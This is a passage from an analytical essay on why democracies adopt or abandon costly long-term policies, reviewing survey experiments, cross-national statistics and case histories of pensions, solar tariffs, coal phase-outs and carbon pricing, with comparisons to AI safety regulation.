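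Barnfield tested whether people prefer early benefits because they expect to be alive for them. If so, support should fall sharply around the date when respondents expect to die, but it didn't. Respondents aged 20 to 34 hardly distinguished between benefits arriving in 50 years and in 65, although most of them could expect to die between those dates. But their support fell by 12 points between 65 years and 100, when nearly all of them would be dead. Parents and non-parents answered alike, as did people on the left and right. Barnfield takes these results as a sign that uncertainty may be the real cause. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary uncertainty, and people could also care less about distant events for reasons unrelated to their own lifespan.

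The British respondents did weigh size against delay. They much preferred saving 100,000 lives in the distant future to saving 500 within their lifetime. The Americans may have missed the equivalent trade-off because it required them to compare streams of payments over decades, which is harder than comparing 100,000 lives with 500.

Most of the other experiments Ogami reviews also suggest that voters are only mildly short-sighted. Prior and colleagues found that Americans modestly discounted future gains such as new jobs, and preferred to take losses immediately rather than put them off. In a British survey by Graham and colleagues, most people gave future generations at least as much weight as their own. The exception is Busemeyer's study, in which a majority of German respondents wanted their government to put present needs first.

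Voters are less likely to support a long-term policy if it takes benefits away from people who already receive them. Europeans generally favor spending more on education, but Busemeyer and Garritzmann found that support dropped significantly if the money had to come from pensions or unemployment benefits.

Finnish respondents did not mind waiting up to ten years for a policy's benefits, and American respondents minded only a little. If an AI danger could arrive within that time, a large cost or doubt that the policy will be carried out would probably lose more votes than the delay.

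### Support that costs nothing

These surveys may overstate how many people would accept a cost, because respondents paid nothing and people like to seem public-spirited. The surveys may still correctly show which version of a policy is more popular.

Respondents also did not hear from a campaign against the policy, although two results suggest what effect one might have. In the American survey, the date mattered about a fifth more to distrustful people when the question mentioned paying the costs than when it asked about the reform more generally, and a campaign would mention the costs for months. In the Finnish experiment, a single line saying that either experts or politicians were sceptical reduced support for a policy by about six points.

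The most serious limitation of survey experiments is that they show respondents both the tax and the benefit, while the busy voters in Jacobs's theory notice only the tax. The experiments measure how people judge a policy once they understand it, but an election also depends on how many people hear about it. Real votes are less encouraging, at least on disaster spending, where Healy and Malhotra found that American voters did not reward governments for preparing.

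An experiment also takes only a few minutes. Someone who accepts a higher petrol tax in a survey may feel differently after paying it for three years, and by then a party may be promising to abolish it. Survey experiments are therefore better evidence about whether voters would let a government adopt a policy than about whether it would last.

### Experiments on AI policy

Few experiments have tested AI rules in this way. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, note that most earlier research asked about general attitudes to AI rather than choices between specific kinds of regulation. In December 2025, they ran a conjoint experiment on proposals for AI regulation with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposals varied in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or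 technology firms made the rules, and whether regulation was national or international.

Safety had the largest effect, about four times that of either of the other features. Proposals that put safety first were chosen roughly 56% of the time, against 44% for those that put innovation first, a difference of 12 percentage points. The effect was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China it was small enough to be due to chance. People with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs also preferred safety, but less strongly than everyone else.

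Respondents who chose safety over innovation were accepting some sacrifice, but the proposals did not say how large. None mentioned a price, slower growth or the possibility that China would take the lead. In the Finnish experiment, a large tax increase reduced support for a policy by about 19 points, more than the entire advantage of safety over innovation here. The experiments covered different countries and policies, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they are a good reason not to assume that people would still prefer safety if it were expensive.

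The experiment also provides little evidence about views on catastrophic risk, because it concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Someone who wants safer police software may not want to stop a company from training its next model. The closest evidence on a race with China is that Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

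People who thought AI's effects on society were unpredictable favoured safety more strongly. This comparison between people doesn't prove that seeing AI as unpredictable made them favour safety. Still, it suggests that uncertainty about AI may make people want protection, even though doubts about whether the government will keep its promises make them less willing to pay for it.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that talk of human extinction distracts people from problems AI already causes. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme run by universities in Zurich. Respondents who read dramatic warnings remained just as worried about current problems. In an announcement quoted in *Worries about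 AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes wrote that people gave priority throughout to present threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

So a campaigner can warn about extinction without making people forget about the risk to their jobs, but warnings about jobs may win more support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages with 1,063 respondents. Messages about risks to jobs and to children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

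Losing a job differs from human extinction in much more than its date, so this result does not prove that voters ignore distant dangers. Job loss is familiar, it happens to people respondents know, and nobody doubts that it is possible. Respondents might react in much the same way to a warning of extinction next year. Being worried or wanting to join a campaign is also not the same as accepting a cost.

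A more direct experiment would describe one harm, such as an engineered epidemic, and one rule meant to prevent it. It would vary the date of the danger, the price of the rule and the chance that the next government would repeal it. If the date affected support only when repeal was likely, the obstacle would be doubt that the rule would last, and a government could win support by making the rule harder to undo. If people rejected a high price even for a rule that was certain to last, the government would have to make the rule cheaper or find somebody else to pay.

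## Statistical comparisons of countries, elections and laws

Unlike survey answers, records of taxes, spending and elections can show what happens when people bear the real costs of a policy, such as a fuel tax or a mine closure, and then vote. But nobody assigned these policies at random. Denmark, for example, taxes energy far more heavily than the United States, and the two countries also differ in almost everything else. Every comparison of this kind therefore rests on an assumption about what would have happened without the policy, and some of these assumptions are much less plausible than others.

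### Electoral rules and the cost of energy

Jacobs predicts that governments with more electoral safety will impose more short-term costs. Electoral safety is hard to observe directly, so researchers often start with electoral rules. *Proportional systems* give parties seats roughly in line with their votes. In *majoritarian systems*, the leading candidate in each district wins the seat, so a governing party can lose many seats when its vote falls slightly. Proportional systems also tend to produce coalitions, which make it harder for voters to know whom to blame, and a party that loses votes may still join the next coalition.

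Finnegan (2022), in *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking*, tested whether these rules affect climate policy in rich democracies. He also examined *concertation*, some governments' routine bargaining with employers and unions before sending a bill to parliament. Concertation is one source of what Jacobs calls institutional capacity, because a government that bargains regularly with industry can credibly promise it compensation.

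The working paper behind the study, *Institutions, climate change* (2019), measures the cost of each country's policies with a single number, $\lambda$, in the equation $Z = p + \lambda$. $Z$ is the full cost to a user of one more unit of carbon-based energy, $p$ is the world market price, and $\lambda$ is the gap that government policy creates between them. The gap combines the effects of taxes, subsidies, regulations and emissions permits. In data on 18 countries from 1995 to 2009, it averaged $655 per ton of oil equivalent in Denmark and $13 in France. In Australia, Canada and the United States it was negative, meaning that policy made this energy cheaper than the world market price.

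Policy cost more in countries with more proportional elections, and households there paid more of the cost than industry did. In the least proportional countries, Finnegan detected no difference between what households and industry paid. This difference in who paid supports the theory better than the higher overall cost does. If proportional countries had greener cultures, they might well charge everybody more. The theory predicts that the extra cost will fall on voters, because proportional rules protect governments from voters.

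Concertation was also associated with costlier policy. Finnegan scored it from 0 to 2 and found that each extra point went with a rise of 0.141 in the cost measure when countries were compared with each other, but 0.046, about a third as much, when each country was compared with itself in other years. The smaller estimate is more trustworthy because it removes the influence of national traits that stay the same, such as geography or the electoral system. The drop suggests that much of the gap between countries comes from something other than concertation, although 15 years may be too short for its full effect to appear. The smaller estimate also depends on just nine countries, since concertation did not change in the others.

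Nearly all of the extra cost under concertation fell on households, and the effect on industry was too small to distinguish from zero. Finnegan interprets this as compensation, with industry getting exemptions in return for not campaigning against the policy. The price data may understate what industry gave up, because they leave out the voluntary agreements to cut emissions that Danish, Dutch and German firms made with their governments.

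### What eighteen countries can show

Electoral rules hardly change within a country, so the test of their effect has only 18 data points. Finnegan's check on this test controls for five other country characteristics, such as European Union membership and fossil fuel production. Fitting this model leaves only 11 independent pieces of information for estimating how much the result could be due to chance. In a sample this small, one unusual country can greatly affect the result.

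Proportional elections and concertation also tend to occur together. When Finnegan combined them into one scale, the scale correlated at 0.85 with an established measure of "consensus democracy", a style of government that shares power widely. Few countries have one without the other, so the sample can show that consensus democracies charge more for energy but provides little evidence about which of their features is responsible. Finnegan finds that bargaining has a larger effect where elections are more proportional, but this result is statistically significant only at the loosest conventional threshold.

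I worry most about the assumption that a high energy price is an investment in the climate. Governments tax petrol and heating oil partly because the taxes raise a lot of money, so a finance minister may support them without considering the climate.

The study still counts that money as climate policy. A narrower measure can also give a different result. Campos and colleagues cite research that links this kind of bargaining with weaker carbon pricing. Both results can be true if bargaining countries tax energy heavily in general but exempt the industries that emit the most carbon.

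Finnegan also expects consensus democracies to reverse policies less often, because all the main parties and industries have agreed to them. That is plausible, but his regressions measure how costly policies were, not how often governments repealed them, so they are better evidence about adoption and strength than about survival.

### Governments that expect to win

Electoral safety also varies between parties in the same country, because some are far more likely than others to be in the next government. Jacques's *Electoral competition and the party politics of public investments* compares party manifestos across the rich countries of the OECD. It pairs each party's estimated chance of entering the cabinet with how much of its manifesto deals with different long-term investments.

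If voters' impatience were the only cause of short-sighted government, a party certain to lose could propose long-term investments as freely as one certain to win, because neither would gain much by pleasing a few more voters. But if parties also hold back because a successor might divert the money or take the credit, the parties with the worst prospects should propose the least. The share of a party's manifesto devoted to technology and infrastructure rose steadily with its chance of office, which fits the second explanation and suggests that time inconsistency affects politicians as well as firms.

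Other investments followed different patterns. Parties wrote most about education when the race was close, probably because parents, students and teachers benefit soon. What they wrote about the environment depended on whether they were on the left or the right, not on their chance of winning. The closeness of the race also made no difference in countries whose institutions force governments to share power, where a party that leaves office can often still block changes to policies it started.

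Parties can make manifesto promises without acting on them, so the study is weak evidence about what they do in office. Fuel taxes are a better test. *Changing prices in a changing climate* (Finnegan, 2018) examined how these taxes vary with the competitiveness of elections, and Jacques summarises Finnegan's research as showing that petrol taxes are higher when politicians are insulated from punishment by voters. Electoral safety may therefore have little effect on what parties promise about the environment but still affect what they are willing to tax.

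### Fuel taxes after the oil shock

In 1973, the price of oil jumped for every industrial country at once. *The Institutional Sources of Economic Transformation* (Finnegan et al., 2025) uses this shock to compare how different institutions responded to the same pressure. Its main statistical method, generalized synthetic control, uses how other countries changed over time to estimate what a country would have done under different circumstances. The paper supplements this method with case studies.

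They found that proportional elections and strong welfare states helped governments impose costs on consumers. A welfare state helps because households that can rely on unemployment pay and public health care have less to fear from a higher fuel bill. Independent bureaucracies and bargaining with industry helped governments impose costs on producers. The bargaining result is hard to reconcile with Finnegan's climate study, where bargaining raised costs for households but hardly for industry. The missing voluntary agreements or the different period might explain the difference.

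Campos and colleagues report that proportional countries with strong welfare states kept fuel taxes high after the shock, while majoritarian countries let them fall by 20% to 40% in real terms over the next decade. They add that proportional countries kept the taxes only where unions supported the policy or stayed neutral. The study's abstract includes neither the figures nor the condition about unions, so both are second-hand and less certain than the general finding.

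If the figures are right, they don't necessarily mean that any parliament voted to cut a tax. A tax fixed in cents per gallon loses about 39% of its real value in ten years if prices rise by 5% a year. A government afraid to raise the tax can let inflation reduce it, and few voters will notice. An article in The Conversation about the research describes more visible failures in the 1970s, when American attempts to cut oil imports, from petrol taxes to efficiency rules, withered under political opposition.

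The comparison assumes that the oil shock put similar pressure on every country. All of them faced the same rise in the world price, but the United States produced much of its own oil, while many European countries imported nearly all of theirs. A country that depends on imports has a stronger reason to keep fuel taxes high, whatever its electoral system.

### Voters reward relief but not preparation

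If voters rewarded governments for preventing harm, electoral safety would matter much less. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether they do, using federal spending on natural disasters and results from five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between counties, such as a Florida county that gets hurricanes and an Ohio county that doesn't. They also removed national swings that affected every county in the same year.

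The president's party gained votes in counties where the government had spent more on disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's share of a county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Spending on preparation, such as flood defences, didn't gain votes. Its estimated effect was slightly below zero, and even the highest value within the margin of error was less than a sixth of the effect of relief.

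Preparation was nevertheless the better use of money. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a 1% increase in preparation spending reduced later damage by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion over the three years before an election, so an extra $6.7 million of spending saved about $49 million, or $7.37 per dollar. A flood barrier lasts much longer than three years, so Healy and Malhotra added the savings from later terms, reduced by 4% a year for interest and 6% a year for wear, and arrived at about $15 per dollar. These are averages, and the next project would probably save less than those already built.

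The government spent most of the money on relief, which won more votes than preparation. From 1985 to 2004, relief spending averaged $3.05 billion a year and preparation spending $195 million. Relief rose from $5 per person before the 1988 election to $68 before the 2004 election, while preparation, excluding grants to fire departments, fell from $1.41 to $0.53.

Healy and Malhotra's tests give little support to the idea that short-sightedness is why voters don't reward preparation. Voters did not reward it even when a project started and finished within one presidential term, and relief paid in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief spread over three years. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, and not when it benefited everyone, as clearing debris does.

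This doesn't rule out impatience, because a flood barrier finished before an election still prevents no damage until the river rises. It also doesn't show whether voters would reward preparation money paid directly to them, such as a grant to strengthen a roof. Too little preparation spending took that form to tell whether its effect was zero or as large as that of relief. Still, the finding is discouraging for rules against AI disasters, because they protect everybody without paying anyone.

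The study's weakest point is that presidents choose where relief goes. Counties received about 1.8% more relief for each additional percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party at the previous election. Healy and Malhotra control for past votes, but if officials also sent money where they expected the most gratitude, the estimated effect of relief on votes would be larger than its effect elsewhere. This problem affects the estimated reward for relief more than the finding that voters don't reward preparation, because preparation spending showed no such favouritism.

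### Coal towns that were offered a deal

Voters might forgive a cost if the government compensates them for it. Spain's Socialist government negotiated a "Just Transition Agreement" for coal-mining areas shortly before the 2019 national election. *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2023) compares the change in the party's vote share in coal-mining municipalities with the change elsewhere. For example, if the party had gained 6 points in other municipalities and 7.8 in mining ones, the estimated effect of the agreement would be the difference, 1.8 points.

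The actual difference was 1.8 points, in the government's favour. In *Political costs of phasing out coal may be fewer than expected*, further tests and interviews suggest that the gain came from the unions' support for the agreement. A union that has negotiated a promise of retraining or new investment can judge better than a miner whether the government will keep it, and can make trouble if the government breaks it. Union support would then make the policy more certain as well as win votes.

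The method assumes that, without the agreement, the party's vote would have changed in the same way in mining towns as elsewhere. It also can't separate the effect of compensation from that of closure, because the towns got both together. To isolate the effect of compensation, a researcher would need similar towns where the mines closed without a deal. People also voted soon after the agreement, so they were responding to a promise. Their votes ten years later, when they know whether the new jobs arrived, would be better evidence about durability.

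Campos and colleagues point out that, besides costing money, compensation gives groups a reason to threaten more opposition if they expect to be paid for dropping it. Small, declining industries are the easiest to pay off. Developers of frontier models would be hard to pay off because they expect to grow and a halt would take enormous profits from them.

### Whether laws last and whether they work

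Jordan and Moore report that 81% of European Union climate instruments adopted since 1992 remain in force, one of the few broad counts of policy survival. The yearly rate of loss this implies depends on how old the instruments are. If they were adopted 15 years ago on average, about 1.4% disappeared each year. In the worked example of a rule whose benefits come only at the end, that rate would hardly affect whether the rule was worth adopting. But if many of the instruments were only a few years old, the yearly rate would be much higher.

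The count also classes an instrument as surviving if the EU has since rewritten it. Rewriting can keep a policy effective, but it also lets a government weaken a policy without repealing it. Campos and colleagues cite a study that found this danger in the framework climate laws of Germany, Ireland and New Zealand. The EU has achieved its 81% without an independent regulator for the climate or the environment, which Sprinz and Tørstad note it has never managed to create.

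A law that survives may still have little effect. One cross-national study in Campos and colleagues' review finds that climate laws cut emissions by only 0.78% at first and 1.79% eventually. Another study, covering 169 countries from 2000 to 2021, compares countries before and after they set up a climate ministry. Emissions fell by a cumulative 1.06 tons per person over five years, but the new ministries had no detectable effect in countries with weak administrations. Governments may create such ministries when they already intend to cut emissions, so part of the reduction might have happened anyway. The difference between countries with strong and weak administrations is harder to explain this way, and it is relevant to AI laws that depend on a small new office to read reports or supervise audits.

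The value of keeping promises to firms is easier to study in American electricity, because each state regulates its own companies. Lim and Yurukoglu estimate that capital would be 59% higher if regulators' promises were credible and technology, costs and demand stayed the same. This estimate comes from a model, and nobody has observed such a case. They also find that regulators sympathetic to the industry can partly substitute for a binding promise. Conservative regulators encourage investment by allowing companies higher returns, but they also audit them less strictly, and the companies become less efficient.

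### Veto points before and after adoption

Veto points seem to have opposite effects at different stages of a policy's life. Madden's study of OECD countries, cited by Campos and colleagues, found that veto points systematically reduced the adoption of climate policies. The estimate for veto points in Finnegan's climate study is also negative, but could easily be due to chance. Neither result supports Jacobs's more favourable view of veto points, though climate policy is a poor test of it because polluters bear so little of the damage.

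After adoption, the same institutions can protect a policy. Germany's upper house, for example, blocked cuts to renewable energy subsidies in 2012. To see how large both effects can be, suppose supporters try to pass a law once every four-year term and, after it passes, opponents try to repeal it once every term. Each attempt has a 50% chance of getting past each veto point, independently of the others.

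| | One veto point | Three veto points |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption within two terms | 75% | 23% |
| Chance that an adopted law survives three terms | 12.5% | 67% |
| Share of terms with the law in force, in the very long run | 50% | 50% |

The extra veto points make both adoption and repeal rarer, but over a very long period they don't change the share of time the law is in force. The country with three veto points would probably act too late against a danger expected within eight years, but a law adopted there is much less likely to be repealed, which helps if the danger lasts for decades.

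The long-run result changes if one side is stronger. If supporters have a 60% chance of getting through each veto point and opponents have 40%, the law is in force 60% of the time with one veto point and 77% of the time with three. If opponents have that advantage instead, the figures are 40% and 23%. The stronger side gains from extra veto points because it is much more likely to get through all of them. This fits Campos and colleagues' conclusion that institutions amplify existing power more than they override it.

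Real veto points are not independent, since one party may control several of them and a single election can change who controls them all. They also do not protect a policy that needs regular updating. A second chamber that can block the repeal of a fuel tax can also block the increase needed to keep up with inflation, or the lowering of an outdated compute threshold.

The statistical evidence is better on how veto points affect whether laws pass than on whether they protect laws afterward. Researchers can compare how many laws different countries passed, but they can study survival only among laws that passed. In a country with many veto points, those laws had broad support from the start and might have lasted just as long without the veto points.

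### Democracies and autocracies

Elections cause so many of these difficulties that some people wonder whether autocracies handle long-term problems better. The usual example is China, which has five-year plans and builds solar and wind farms quickly. An autocrat need not fear losing an election, but may still choose to spend public money on palaces or the army.

Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, compared more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019. They could not observe what rulers wanted, so they inferred it from results. Their measure, which they call "long-term benevolence", is the shared variation in several indicators, including signs of a commitment to good decision-making and the priority given to health, education and other public goods. Denmark, Germany and Japan scored high on it in the 2010s, and Syria, Venezuela and Yemen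 scored low.

After allowing for other differences between countries, they found that democracies scored higher in all six decades. The gap was always above 0.85 standard deviations, and in four decades it was above one. A gap of one standard deviation would put the average democracy above about 84% of autocracies if both groups' scores followed bell curves with that spread.

An average could hide a few excellent autocrats among many bad ones. Growth rates fit that pattern, varying more among autocracies than among democracies, with both economic miracles and collapses. Millemaci and colleagues found no such pattern in long-term benevolence. Whatever passing score they chose, democracies were at least as likely as autocracies to reach it. They conclude that fast-growing autocracies probably pursued growth because it served the regime. There are exceptions such as Singapore, the standard example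 of far-sighted rule by a dominant leader, which scores high.

Countries that become democratic may already differ in ways that help them govern well, so democracy might not be the cause of the higher scores. To address this, Millemaci and colleagues also used historical influences on democracy, including irrigation and exposure to the medieval Western and Eastern churches. This method works only if those influences affect present-day government through democracy alone. But centuries of church influence could easily have affected schooling, family life and trust as well, and Millemaci and colleagues attach caveats to their results.

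A larger problem for the question of costly policies is that the index counts services such as hospitals and schools, which have long-term benefits but also please people who vote at the next election. A democracy could score high by providing popular services while refusing to raise a fuel tax or restrict a profitable technology. The study is good evidence against the belief that autocrats usually look after their people's future, but it doesn't show whether democracies will accept a cost when the benefit is distant and nobody receives a service in the meantime.

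## Histories of costly long-term policies: pensions, energy and carbon prices

Statistical comparisons can show that some kinds of country accept higher costs than others, but they rarely show who wanted what or in what order things happened. A detailed history can show both. In 1985, Margaret Thatcher's ministers proposed a large, costly investment in private pensions and dropped it after employers objected. Anyone who saw only the final law would think they had never wanted to invest.

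Researchers call this method *process tracing*. They ask what each theory implies about the steps leading to a decision, then look for those steps in the record. Politicians' own explanations are useful but not enough. Jacobs (2011), in *Process Tracing and Ideational Theories*, notes that politicians may have strategic reasons to disguise their motives. Voters also tend to elect people who share their views, so the policy a politician believes in is often also the one that helps them win elections. Jacobs therefore advises following events over long periods, well beyond the meeting where ministers decided.

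### Two pension investments that lasted

By 1982, Social Security was close to running out of money. President Reagan had proposed large benefit cuts, while unions and liberal Democrats wanted to fill the gap from the general budget. According to Jacobs, neither side's first choice involved building up a surplus for later. But Republicans held the White House and the Senate, and Democrats held the House, so each side could block the other. Both also feared inaction, because unions thought the system might collapse and business thought Congress would rescue it with general taxes, which would make it too easy to raise benefits afterward.

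The 1983 US Social Security reform imposed costs on workers, employers and pensioners. An earlier law had scheduled the combined payroll tax on workers and employers to rise from 10.8% of wages to 12.4% by 1990, and the reform brought the intermediate steps forward, raising the rate to 11.4% in 1984 and 12.12% in 1988. Pensioners waited six extra months for an inflation increase, and better-off pensioners began paying tax on their benefits. The retirement age was also set to rise from 65 to 67, but only starting in 2000. Up to 1989, the immediate tax increases and benefit cuts totaled more than half a percent of national income.

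The 12.4% rate is still in force, apart from a temporary cut in 2011 and 2012, when the general budget replaced the lost revenue. The investment lasted but was too small, and the Roosevelt Institute (2026) expects the shortfall to reopen the whole question of reform.

Canada reformed its public pensions without an emergency. In the mid-1990s, actuaries projected that contributions to the Canada Pension Plan would have to rise from 5.6% of earnings to 14.2% by 2030. Ontario's conservative government, which was close to business, wanted benefit cuts and a 10% limit on contributions. Quebec's government, which had ties to the unions, rejected most cuts and wanted contributions to rise gradually. Each province had an effective veto. Under the 1998 settlement, contributions rose to 9.9% within six years and benefits fell slightly. On earnings of C$30,000, that meant C$1,290 more a year, shared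 between worker and employer, to avoid an eventual increase of C$2,580.

The C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, reported that the plan's fund could grow from about C$41 billion in 1994 to as much as C$145 billion in 2005. The fund reached only about C$81 billion in 2005 but passed C$700 billion in 2025. The 9.9% rate still applied that year, with a further contribution to pay for larger pensions.

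Canada invested without the kind of cash crisis that might explain why Congress acted in 1983. Its governing Liberals faced a divided opposition, as Thatcher did, so weak opponents can't explain why Canada invested and Britain didn't. Jacobs's explanation, that groups accept a cost when they cannot pass it to somebody else, still holds up fairly well.

### One investment avoided and one undone

Thatcher's original plan would have phased out the state earnings-related pension and required everyone to save in an employer's scheme or a personal pension. Existing pensioners still had to be paid, so for a time society would have paid for their pensions while also saving for future ones. Firms with their own pension schemes faced an immediate extra payroll tax of 3 percentage points, and the government expected to lose £1 billion in the first year. The plan would have saved £26 billion a year by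 2033.

Employers had good reason to want reform, because without it the contributions they shared with workers would rise from 2% of earnings in 1991 to 10.6% in 2033. But they would get most of the saving at no cost if the government cut future pensions, which its huge majority allowed it to do. Their objections helped the Treasury, which had disliked the plan's cost from the start, win the argument in cabinet. Personal pensions became voluntary, and the expected cost fell to £750 million over five years. Britain did eventually require employers to contribute, and since 2019 they have had to pay at least 3% of most employees' qualifying earnings into a pension unless the employee opts out.

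In 1935 Congress adopted a long-term plan for funding Social Security, and then dismantled it. The original Act set the combined payroll tax at 2% from 1937 and scheduled it to reach 6% by 1949. The surplus was meant to build a reserve of $47 billion by 1980, and interest on the reserve would keep later taxes down. *Financing Social Security, 1939–1949* (2007), by the Social Security Administration's historian, traces what happened to this schedule.

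In 1939, the Roosevelt administration gave up the tax increase due the next year in return for benefits for workers' families. It intended this as a one-time exception, but Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau had told Congress that the fund never needed to hold more than three times the highest yearly payout expected over the next five years. Then the war put nearly everyone to work, and many older people postponed retirement. By the summer of 1944, the fund held almost ten times that payout. Members of Congress concluded that the tax was too high, although officials warned that the retirements had only been delayed.

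Congress passed eight laws cancelling or postponing increases in the Social Security payroll tax between 1939 and 1947, most of them for about a year at a time. Roosevelt vetoed one, but Congress overrode him. He complained that it was unsound "to enact a tax law and then defer the taxes year after year". The rate stayed at 2% until 1950, and the programme was almost certainly out of long-term balance throughout. Hardly anyone noticed, because Congress had no usable long-range estimate of what each freeze would cost.

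The Social Security surplus was meant to pay for later pensions, but legislators took it as proof that the payroll tax was unnecessary. They could make the same argument against an AI safety rule if years pass without a disaster. After 1950, trustees' reports gave Congress a single long-range estimate for judging proposals, which made the cost of postponement much easier to see, but no such estimate exists for AI rules.

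### Solar subsidies in Germany and Britain

Germany and Britain both paid owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity, called a feed-in tariff, and recovered the cost through electricity bills. By 2012, solar support cost Germany over €7 billion a year. Britain's cost about £1 billion when the government cut it sharply. Lockwood compared the two countries and attributed much of the difference to institutions, according to a summary by Campos and colleagues.

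Britain opened its feed-in tariff scheme in 2010 and capped the total cost of such policies the next year. In the summer of 2015, officials realised that spending would exceed the cap, and in February 2016 the government cut solar tariffs for new installations by 64% to 85%. It closed the scheme to new applicants in 2019. Germany also cut its tariffs repeatedly as panels became cheaper, but it kept supporting new installations and in 2021 set a target of 100 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030.

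**Coalition government** spread the blame in Germany, where the two largest parties often governed together and both supported solar power. In Britain, newspapers attacked "green stealth taxes", and the parties fought over energy bills. But the British cuts weaken this explanation, because they came from a majority government that had just won an election and did not have to face voters for years. The coalition before it had introduced the spending limit.

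**Exemptions for industry** removed a powerful group of opponents. German energy-intensive firms won relief from the surcharge in 2003, and later governments extended it to many more businesses. British firms got a narrower exemption only in 2015. German households paid more as a result, but the country's lower inequality limited the burden on poor households. In 2010, Germany spent about four times as large a share of its national income on renewable energy as Britain did, but the cost to its poorest tenth of households was only about twice as large a share of their income.

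New employers gave German solar power political weight. The industry employed more than 110,000 people in 2011, while Britain's had around 10,000 in 2015, mostly installers. But Chinese competition had already shrunk German solar manufacturing by 2013, when the argument over costs peaked, so employers can't be the whole reason the policy survived. Ownership may have mattered more. Cooperatives and town utilities owned many German installations and could lobby together, while the million or so British households with panels by 2020 were not organised.

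Germany's upper house, which represents the states, blocked tariff cuts in 2012, but an amended law with gentler cuts of 20% to 29% passed that June. The states thus softened the cuts and kept the policy going, while Britain had no comparable body that could force a compromise.

### Were German tariffs constitutionally protected?

Campos and colleagues attribute two decades of German investment to "constitutional entrenchment" of the tariffs, which they say only a supermajority could amend. This account is mostly wrong, so it is not strong evidence for writing long-term policies into constitutions.

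The claim rests on *Too Good to Be True?* (May and Chiappinelli, 2022), a mathematical model with a numerical application, not a history of German law. An earlier presentation with the same title (May and Chiappinelli, 2019) states the point more narrowly, saying that a qualified majority is needed to change support *retrospectively*, for owners who have already built. Ordinary legislation could change the terms for everyone else, and often did. *Inside the Energiewende*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists versions of the renewable energy law from 2000, 2004, 2009, 2012, 2014 and 2017.

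Protecting existing owners is still valuable because it directly addresses time inconsistency. Spain cut payments to existing renewable plants between 2010 and 2013, even though its support cost slightly less per unit of electricity than Germany's (€34 per megawatt-hour against €36.90). The model suggests that Germany also kept its word because its other power stations were dirtier, so renewable electricity prevented more pollution there. May and Chiappinelli also warn that no legal protection is complete, since a government can leave the tariff unchanged and tax the owner instead.

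### Paying for the end of coal

German mining unions were strong enough to delay the end of coal power, so the government negotiated. A commission that included unions, companies, mining regions and environmental groups proposed a deal in 2019, and parliament put most of it into law the next year. Coal power would end by 2038. Campos and colleagues write that unions extracted €40 billion, but that money is mainly long-term aid to the mining regions. Lignite companies were promised another €4.35 billion, and older workers received separate support.

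The deal was expensive, and its late end date allowed years of extra emissions, but the timetable could still be shortened. In 2022, the energy company RWE agreed to stop burning lignite in western Germany by 2030, eight years early. Compensation can make a policy easier to strengthen later, though high carbon prices probably helped too. As with Spain's coal towns, the people who had to be paid were few and easy to find.

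### Australia's carbon price

Before the 2010 election, Australia's Labor prime minister, Julia Gillard, promised there would be no carbon tax under a government she led. Labor lost its majority and needed the Greens and independents to govern. Together they passed a carbon price that began in July 2012 at A$23 a tonne and applied to a few hundred large emitters.

The Australian government expected its carbon price to cost the average household A$9.90 a week and offered A$10.10 in tax cuts and higher benefits. Tony Abbott, the opposition leader, promised to abolish the carbon price but let people keep the tax cuts and pension increases, so repeal would cost households nothing.

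Tony Abbott had pledged to repeal Australia's carbon price before it took effect, so firms had little reason to make investments that depended on it. His coalition won the election in September 2013. The Senate rejected repeal in March 2014, but new senators took their seats in July and the Senate then voted for it, 39 to 32. The Senate's power to block the repeal had delayed it by a few months. The same Senate refused to abolish the public bank that finances clean energy, whose projects and customers gave it political support.

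### Canada's consumer charge

Canada tried to avoid the Australian mistake by returning about 90% of the money from its fuel charge directly to households. The charge began in April 2019 at C$20 a tonne in provinces without an adequate carbon-pricing system of their own, and was due to reach C$170 by 2030. It survived two federal elections and a challenge in the Supreme Court. In 2021, even the Conservative opposition proposed a consumer carbon price. Then inflation rose, and a new Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, campaigned to abolish the charge under the slogan "axe the tax".

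By 2024, the charge was C$80 a tonne, or about 17.6 cents on a litre of petrol. A family of four in Ontario received C$280 every three months. Drivers saw the price whenever they filled up, but the rebate was a bank deposit that was easy to miss. Mildenberger and colleagues (2022), in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing*, surveyed Canadians before, during and after the charge's introduction. Many did not know about the rebate or underestimated it. Telling people the true amount did not increase support and may have reduced it, especially among Conservative voters. People's party influenced their view of the rebate more than what they gained from it.

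Canada's government also weakened its own case in October 2023 by exempting home heating oil from the carbon price for three years, which mainly helped the Atlantic provinces. Voters elsewhere could reasonably ask why anyone needed an exemption if the rebate left most families better off.

Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as Liberal leader and prime minister in March 2025. His cabinet set Canada's consumer carbon charge to zero from 1 April by regulation, without a vote in parliament. The Liberals won an election four weeks later. The final rebate went out in April, and the families who stood to lose money without it had no organisation to fight for it.

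Carney kept the separate price on industrial emissions, which a factory pays only on emissions above a standard for its industry. This gives it a reason to cut each extra tonne without charging it for all of them. Few voters see the bill. But Saskatchewan stopped charging its industrial price in April 2025, and Alberta froze its own at C$95 a tonne in May. Firms in Alberta can use credits instead of paying, and these traded far below that price. In November, Alberta and the federal government agreed to work towards an effective price of C$130 a tonne.

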